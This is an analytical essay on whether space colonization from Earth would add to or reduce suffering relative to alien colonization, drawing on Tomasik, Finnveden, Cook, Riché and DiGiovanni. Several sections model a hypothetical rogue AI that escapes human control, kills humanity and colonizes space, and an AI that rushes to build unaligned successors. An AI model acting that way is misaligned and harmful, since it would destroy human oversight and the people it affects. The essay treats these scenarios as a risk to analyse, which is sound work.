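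Hanson and colleagues argue that humanity appeared early because expansionist, or "grabby", civilizations will eventually fill the universe, leaving no empty space where a civilization like ours could arise. They estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume and that we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. On this account, P, the probability that aliens would colonize later if Earth did not, is close to 1.

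We would see no sign of the aliens yet because they travel so fast. In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, Aaronson describes a sphere growing at nearly the speed of light, whose surface arrives soon after the first light from it. Few observers would ever live in that short interval. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that expansion might not be visible at all, because machines might spread without harvesting energy on the scale of galaxies. That would weaken Hanson's estimate of the aliens' speed, which he and his co-authors infer from the lack of visible alien volumes. It would affect Finnveden's main result less, since that assumes only that no colonizers have reached our galaxy, but the assumption would be false if such machines were already here undetected.

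Tristan Cook rebuilt and extended the grabby aliens model in 2022 and found that the conclusion depends on the anthropic rule used. With SIA, or with ADT for someone who cares about total welfare, other grabby civilizations will almost certainly exist in the part of the universe we could affect. With the self-sampling assumption (SSA), Cook is about 85% confident that there will be none.

That second result contradicts Hanson and colleagues, whose reasoning implicitly uses SSA. Cook thinks they apply it inconsistently. They treat us as typical of observers on planets with a lifespan like Earth's when arguing that there are many hard steps, but as typical of all civilizations, including those around long-lived stars, when arguing that we are early. If we are typical of all civilizations, the simplest explanation of our early date is that there are few hard steps or that long-lived stars are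 poorly suited to life, without any deadline. After Hanson replied, Cook agreed that there are separate biological reasons to expect more than three hard steps. Cook's result under SSA also depends on doubt about whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. If they certainly can, even SSA makes grabby aliens likely.

### What happens without the copies

In *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, a series of posts, Maxime Riché (2025) estimates that if Earth did not colonize space, aliens would colonize 84% of what Earth would have, or 64% on conservative inputs. The lower figure is Finnveden's, and Riché obtained the higher one by measuring areas on one of Cook's graphs. Allowing for stars that would burn out before the aliens arrived reduces the 84% to about 79%.

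| Model | What it estimates | Counting copies | Not counting copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik | Chance that aliens colonize our region | At most about 70% | No figure |
| Cook | Chance of grabby aliens in the part of the universe we could affect | Nearly 100% | About 15% |
| Finnveden | Fraction of Earth's share that others would take | 64% | At most 1% |
| Riché, using Cook's model | Fraction of Earth's share that others would take | 84% | At most 50% |

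The limits of 1% and 50% are Riché's. The gap between them comes mostly from the priors. Finnveden deliberately began with a pessimistic prior, in which the median estimate is that life starts on one planet in 10^100. When copies count, the choice of prior hardly matters. Moving the median to one origin of life per planet changes the result for f only from 3.9 × 10^-17 to 4.0 × 10^-17. When copies don't count, almost nothing raises the estimate above the prior, so the prior largely determines the result. The 1% is therefore weak evidence that no aliens would come, but it shows how much of the 64% comes from counting copies.

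Tomasik accepts ADT, so by his own rule he should act on the higher figures, even though he need not believe them as probabilities. If colonization from Earth would cause 100 units of suffering, and aliens would cause just as much in any space they took, then Earth adds 36 units using Finnveden's 64% and 16 using Riché's 84%. Someone who counts only the effects of this one planet should put the addition at 50 units or more on Cook's model, and at nearly 100 on Finnveden's.

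### Another species from Earth

Besides aliens, a second intelligent species might evolve on Earth and colonize space if humanity died out but other complex life survived. Riché notes that Earth should stay habitable for another one to two billion years, and that the possibility of a successor matters even to someone who ignores copies and thinks the rest of the universe is empty. A successor would also lose fairly little by starting late. Interpolation between Finnveden's figures gives a loss of a little under a fifth of the reachable volume for a delay of a billion years.

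The likelihood of a successor depends on the same biology as the early filter. Tomasik's suspicion about the dinosaurs implies that evolution doesn't reliably lead to technology. If one of the hard steps lies between ordinary mammals and technology, repeating it would usually take far longer than the time left. If Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps, a successor is much more likely, since most of the environmental conditions that humans had to wait for would still be in place. Either way, a successor is realistic only if humanity disappears, because humans who survived but chose not to expand would probably still occupy Earth.

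## Comparing the suffering caused by human, AI and alien colonization

Colonization from Earth reduces suffering only if aliens would otherwise settle the same space and cause more suffering there. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik compares the two using scores in which a lower number means more suffering. For the sake of argument, he assigns −0.5 to colonization under humane values and −1 to colonization by a random alien civilization. If P is the probability that aliens would settle the space if Earth did not, the expected score without colonization from Earth is −1 × P. Colonization under humane values therefore causes less expected suffering only if P is above 0.5.

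### If humane values lose control

Colonization from Earth might not reflect human values, because competition could change our descendants' values beyond recognition or a rogue AI could replace humans. Tomasik assumes that colonization would then be as bad as colonization by aliens, with a score of −1. If R is the probability that human values are lost in one of these ways, colonization from Earth has an expected score of −(0.5 + 0.5R), so P has to exceed 0.5 + 0.5R. He sets R at 0.5, which raises the threshold to 0.75, but suspects that R should be higher because dominant powers on Earth have fallen so often.

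Tomasik thinks it is hard to defend a P above 75%, and in his essay on the Fermi paradox he goes no higher than about 70%. At P = 0.7, the answer changes at R = 0.4, and nobody knows R well enough to say which side of 0.4 it falls on. If R is 0.3, Earth scores −0.65 against −0.7 for the aliens, so Earth should colonize. If R is 0.5, Earth scores −0.75 and should stay home.

Tomasik thinks humane values could last only under a "singleton", a single agent or government able to control the competition. The singleton would also need stable values and designers who cared about humane ones. He cites Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that aliens make this harder, because an AI that expected alien rivals might rush to build more powerful successors without checking that they shared its goals. If so, P and R are linked, and evidence that aliens are coming also makes it less likely that Earth's colonization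 would be humane.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz report a more hopeful argument from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Agents who plan far ahead will gather resources whatever they ultimately want, so competition should favour patience rather than selfishness. Tomasik accepts the logic but points out that humane values have only mild control over the world today. He would be surprised if they had much more in the far future.

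Aliens can lose control to their machines too. In a second version of the calculation, Tomasik gives colonization by a rogue AI its own score, H, and assumes that aliens are as likely as humans to build one. Earth's expected score is then RH − 0.5(1 − R), and the aliens' is P × [RH − (1 − R)]. Colonization from Earth is the lesser harm if

P > [RH − 0.5(1 − R)] / [RH − (1 − R)].

At R = 0.5 this simplifies to P > (H − 0.5)/(H − 1). The threshold for P is 0.5 if a rogue AI causes no suffering, and it rises towards 1 as H gets worse. The table lists the thresholds.

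| Chance of losing control (R) | H = 0 | H = −0.5 | H = −1 | H = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The possibility of a terrible rogue AI counts against colonization from Earth, even though aliens might build one too. Such AIs would account for most of the expected suffering on both sides, so the advantage of humane values would matter less. Earth's AI would also certainly have the chance to spread, while the aliens might never exist.

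Tomasik adds that if Earth's choice is linked to the choices of other civilizations, holding back here makes it slightly more likely that they hold back too. He considers this effect weak because he expects such links to be small.

### How much suffering a rogue AI would cause

The usual example of a rogue AI is a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Tomasik argues that such a machine would not be good news for someone who cares only about suffering, even though it would wipe out animal life wherever it went and paperclips feel nothing. A machine clever enough to defeat humanity would also do science, perhaps including experiments on sentient creatures. It would need software that might suffer, and intelligent robots to run its mines and factories. A machine too simple for any of this probably couldn't drive humanity extinct.

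In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik compares a typical rogue AI with one that serves human values. He scores them in arbitrary units and calls the scores made up.

| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-controlled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Useful software and robots that suffer | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
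| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | not scored |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | not scored | −100 |
| Wild animals and simulated nature | not scored | −3.2 |
| Sadists with computing power | not scored | −15 |
| Physics that allows a larger universe or more computation | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | not scored | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228 |

In Tomasik's comparison, human empathy makes experiments gentler, but humans also want far more conscious life around them. He doesn't think most of their simulations would contain intense suffering. He worries that there would be so many simulations that even incidental cruelty, such as violence against conscious monsters in video games, would add up.

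The difference between the totals is much smaller than several of the guesses behind them. Changing one assumption can also overturn the result. An AI built to minimize something, such as cancer, might try to shrink the universe instead of enlarging it. Tomasik would then replace the −100 for physics with about +50, which raises the rogue AI's total to −60.

These scores fit poorly with the first version of his calculation, in which losing control doubles the suffering. On that scale, where humane colonization scores −0.5, a rogue AI causing 92% as much suffering would score about −0.46. With that score and R = 0.5, the threshold for P falls from 0.75 to about 0.66, so a P of 0.7 favours colonization from Earth. The scores are too rough to be conclusive, but they show that the conclusion against colonization from Earth depends on rogue AI causing clearly more suffering than humans.

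Tomasik also gives a reason to expect the paperclip maker to cause less suffering. Once its factories were running, most of the work might be mechanical, with few accidents or conflicts and little need for conscious minds. Humans value variety and new experiences, which probably require much more sentience.

An AI with almost the right goals might be worse than either. Suppose its designers wanted it to create vast numbers of happy simulated people, but it left out details to save computing power, and the people were mentally ill as a result. A paperclip maker would never try to create happy people, and humans in full control would notice the problem and stop it. The danger may therefore be greatest when safety work has only partly succeeded. Sotala and Gloor (2017) likewise think superintelligence could either prevent or cause extreme suffering.

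Tomasik expects a rogue AI to colonize space because almost any goal would give it a reason to build supercomputers there, if only to learn more. Even an AI that only maximized its own reward signal might expand to guard against aliens. If a rogue AI killed everyone, it would probably go on to colonize our region of space, whereas a pandemic that did so could leave the region empty until aliens came.

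### Are humans kinder than aliens?

Tomasik thinks humans are probably more compassionate than the average civilization. They show far more empathy than the average animal on Earth, perhaps because they raise children and trade with one another. But he concedes that some of these conditions may hold for any species that develops technology. He adds that people tend to agree with their own society's morals more than with those of a randomly chosen society. This second argument is weaker, because a society could share most of our morals and still run enormous numbers of painful simulations.

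Human colonization could also be worse because humans would tend to create minds like their own or those of the animals they know, for example by simulating nature for its beauty or keeping simulated pets. Such minds are more likely to suffer in ways we recognize than minds created by random aliens. Aliens could therefore cause less suffering than humans even if they were crueller. If this effect outweighs the benefit of human compassion, colonization from Earth would be more harmful than alien colonization, even if aliens are certain to come.

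Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that alien colonization is probably worse than human colonization. The values we would hold after careful reflection probably depend partly on human culture and the human brain, so our descendants are more likely than aliens to share them. They argue that Ana, a hypothetical pessimist who expects human colonization to be bad, should expect alien colonization to be even worse, and so become less opposed to preventing human extinction. For Chris, a hypothetical optimist, human survival matters less than he thought if alien colonization would also be good, and more if it would be bad.

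Ana should soften her view but need not reverse it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the chance of other colonizers at only 30%, so even if aliens would cause 50% more suffering than humans, human colonization would still more than double the expected total. It is also doubtful that having different values would lead aliens to cause more suffering. Aliens who cared about none of the things we care about might create little that we would call either good or bad.

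In a 2021 critique of their article, Anthony DiGiovanni finds evidence on both sides. Humans have gradually extended moral concern from their tribes to other people and partly to animals. They have also built factory farms and committed genocide, and are unusually prone to planned aggression for a primate. If impartial concern for others follows naturally from cooperation and reasoning, evolved aliens should have it too. If it is an accident of certain human cultures, both aliens and our own descendants may lack it.

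A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay raised a selection effect that would make alien colonization worse. Civilizations that value life regardless of its quality may expand further than those that care how it feels, so they could occupy most colonized space. DiGiovanni found this reasonable but doubted that evolution could produce creatures so single-minded about spreading life.

### How much worse the aliens would have to be

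DiGiovanni reduces the dispute to whether x > 1/P, where x is how many times as much suffering aliens would cause as colonizers from Earth. If this condition holds, colonization from Earth is the lesser harm even if it is bad. With Brauner and Grosse-Holz's 30% for P, the aliens would have to cause more than 3.3 times as much suffering. With Tomasik's 70%, they would have to cause more than 1.43 times as much. Tomasik's calculation has the same form. At R = 0.5, the values are −1 for the aliens and −0.75 for Earth, so x is 1.33 and P has to exceed 0.75.

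This condition is too easy to meet on Earth if x compares suffering in equal amounts of space, because latecomers can reach less space. If aliens had a 70% chance of coming but would take only half the space, they would have to cause about 2.9 times as much suffering per unit of space to meet the stricter condition. DiGiovanni doubts that the evidence supports even the easier condition, though he notes that Brauner and Grosse-Holz don't claim it does.

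Finnveden's condition replaces P with the share of Earth's space that others would eventually take, which already accounts for late arrivals. He says colonization from Earth could be a net benefit if alien colonization would be more than 1.4 times as bad. This threshold matches the rounded share of 70% in his summary. His more precise share of 64% raises the threshold to about 1.56, while Riché's 84% lowers it to 1.19. Riché calculates from Finnveden's model that others would take only 1% when copies don't count, in which case alien colonization would have to be 100 times as bad.

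In his 2025 series, Riché also questions whether there is any difference. The introduction, *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, starts from the idea that humanity's civilization is not special. If we don't know how human ancestry affects the far future, we should expect our civilization to produce about as much value as any other. His speculative guess is that other civilizations would produce 95% to 99% as much value from the same resources, though he uses 90% to be cautious.

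Riché supports this by describing a series of competitions that most lineages would lose. Carbon-based life in water probably starts fastest, only some planets suit it, and one species usually comes to dominate. The richest and most inventive societies then build the first powerful AI. Similar pressures might also give the winners similar feelings and norms. For instance, pain helps any animal avoid injury, and any society needs ways to punish cheats. But the argument is one-sided, because Riché gives the reasons for similarity without reviewing those against it. Civilizations shaped by the same pressures can still differ greatly in what matters most here, such as how they treat minds that have no power.

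One commenter objected that people can influence what humans do in the future but not what aliens do. Riché replied that his hypothesis concerns the expected value of each civilization, not anyone's control over it. The similarity of those expected values affects whether it matters who colonizes space, but where effort can improve the result depends on which civilizations people can influence.

Riché's estimates of the aliens' share and their similarity imply that about 75% of the value of a human future would survive without humans, so preventing extinction would be worth only a quarter as much. Riché accepts that the reduction would be tenfold at most, which may not be enough to change anyone's priorities if the stakes are astronomical. For Tomasik's question, if aliens are similar enough that x equals 1, displacing them can at best cancel the harm of colonization from Earth.

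### Rescuing alien animals

The only benefit of colonization from Earth discussed so far is that it could keep worse colonizers out. The philosopher David Pearce has suggested another benefit, "cosmic rescue missions", in which probes would travel to other planets and relieve the suffering of wild animals there.

Tomasik likes the idea but expects little from it. Nobody has found any such animals, and most alien life may be more like bacteria or plants. Humans might not support the missions either. Environmentalists would want to leave alien habitats alone, and others might not spend the energy unless they also planned to mine the planets. Small capsules that start new life would be easier to send than machines that can manage an existing ecosystem. Earth's animals are already known to be sentient, so the harm from spreading them is more certain.

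Magnus Vinding (2015), in *Anti-natalism and the future of suffering*, is more hopeful about what humanity could do. Anti-natalists think it is wrong to bring new people into existence. Vinding argues that people who want to minimize suffering should not aim for extinction, because humanity has to engage with the world to reduce the suffering in it. Ajantaival (2022) adds that a civilization able and willing to end suffering on Earth might also stop the resources of space from being used in ways that cause much more suffering. But this helps only if the civilization that reaches space has those aims, and Tomasik doubts that it will.

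Brauner and Grosse-Holz extend the idea from alien animals to any harm already in the universe, including possible suffering in basic physical processes. They roughly estimate that humanity's survival would relieve more existing harm than it would create, assuming that future agents will put 40 times as many resources into aims we would endorse on reflection as into directly opposed ones.

DiGiovanni thinks the ratio should be at most 10 to 1. Agents that spread successfully will probably favour more life, so their idea of helping aliens might include greatly increasing the alien population, along with its suffering. With the other inputs unchanged, a ratio of 10 to 1 reverses the result, so the break-even point is between 10 and 40. No evidence about future agents is precise enough to show whether their ratio would be above or below that point.

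### Conflict between civilizations

All these comparisons assume that whoever arrives first keeps the space. Tomasik warns that adding another competitor could be dangerous in itself. Finnveden estimates that if Earth expanded, about 1.7% of the reachable universe would have two civilizations instead of one, which is roughly a third as much space as Earth would reach first. If the resulting conflicts added 0.1 to Earth's side of Tomasik's first calculation, the threshold for P at R = 0.5 would rise from 0.75 to 0.85.

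Civilizations might attack their neighbours for fear of being attacked first. But Sandberg suggests that a defender might be able to destroy everything worth taking, which would remove the motive. Compassion could even become a weakness, because threats to create suffering work only against those who care about it.

Contact might also go well. Finnveden imagines humans paying aliens who experiment on sentient minds to use the future equivalent of anaesthesia. Tomasik expects such bargains to be possible whenever each side gains less and less from additional control. A civilization that already runs a billion galaxies might lose very little by giving up a small amount of computing power.

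### Bargaining with the supporters of colonization

Tomasik doesn't conclude that people who want to reduce suffering should try to stop colonization. He thinks others will continue developing the technology regardless and will end up with most of the world's power. In his view, opponents have at best a tiny chance of complete victory, but a better chance of getting part of what they want if they cooperate. He credits Carl Shulman with persuading him of this after some initial resistance.

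Tomasik proposes that opponents of space colonization accept it in return for stronger safeguards against suffering. Supporters might agree, for example, not to spread wild animals or not to run simulations and software that suffer. The two sides could start now by cancelling donations that work against each other and giving the money to a project they both support.

Uncertainty about aliens also mostly doesn't affect the benefit of safeguards. If colonization from Earth would cause 100 units of suffering and safeguards reduce that to 80, they prevent 20 units whether P is 10% or 90%. P affects only the comparison with what would have happened without colonization from Earth. DiGiovanni and Ajantaival also recommend improving future lives over trying to change whether humanity survives.

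An agreement between people would achieve little if a rogue AI later took control. Tomasik therefore wants people concerned about suffering to stay involved in AI research and to push for designs that would do less harm if people lost control of the AI. He thinks a failed AI that tries to minimize something would be far better than one that tries to maximize something.

Tomasik compares dealings between suffering reducers and supporters of colonization to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but both do better if they keep cooperating. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, the most successful strategies were never the first to cheat. Tomasik advises suffering reducers to follow the same rule and to retaliate temporarily if supporters of colonization offer nothing in return. He also fears that hostility would make "suffering reducers"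 a term of abuse even though most people already care about preventing suffering, much as violent activists have damaged the animal movement's reputation.
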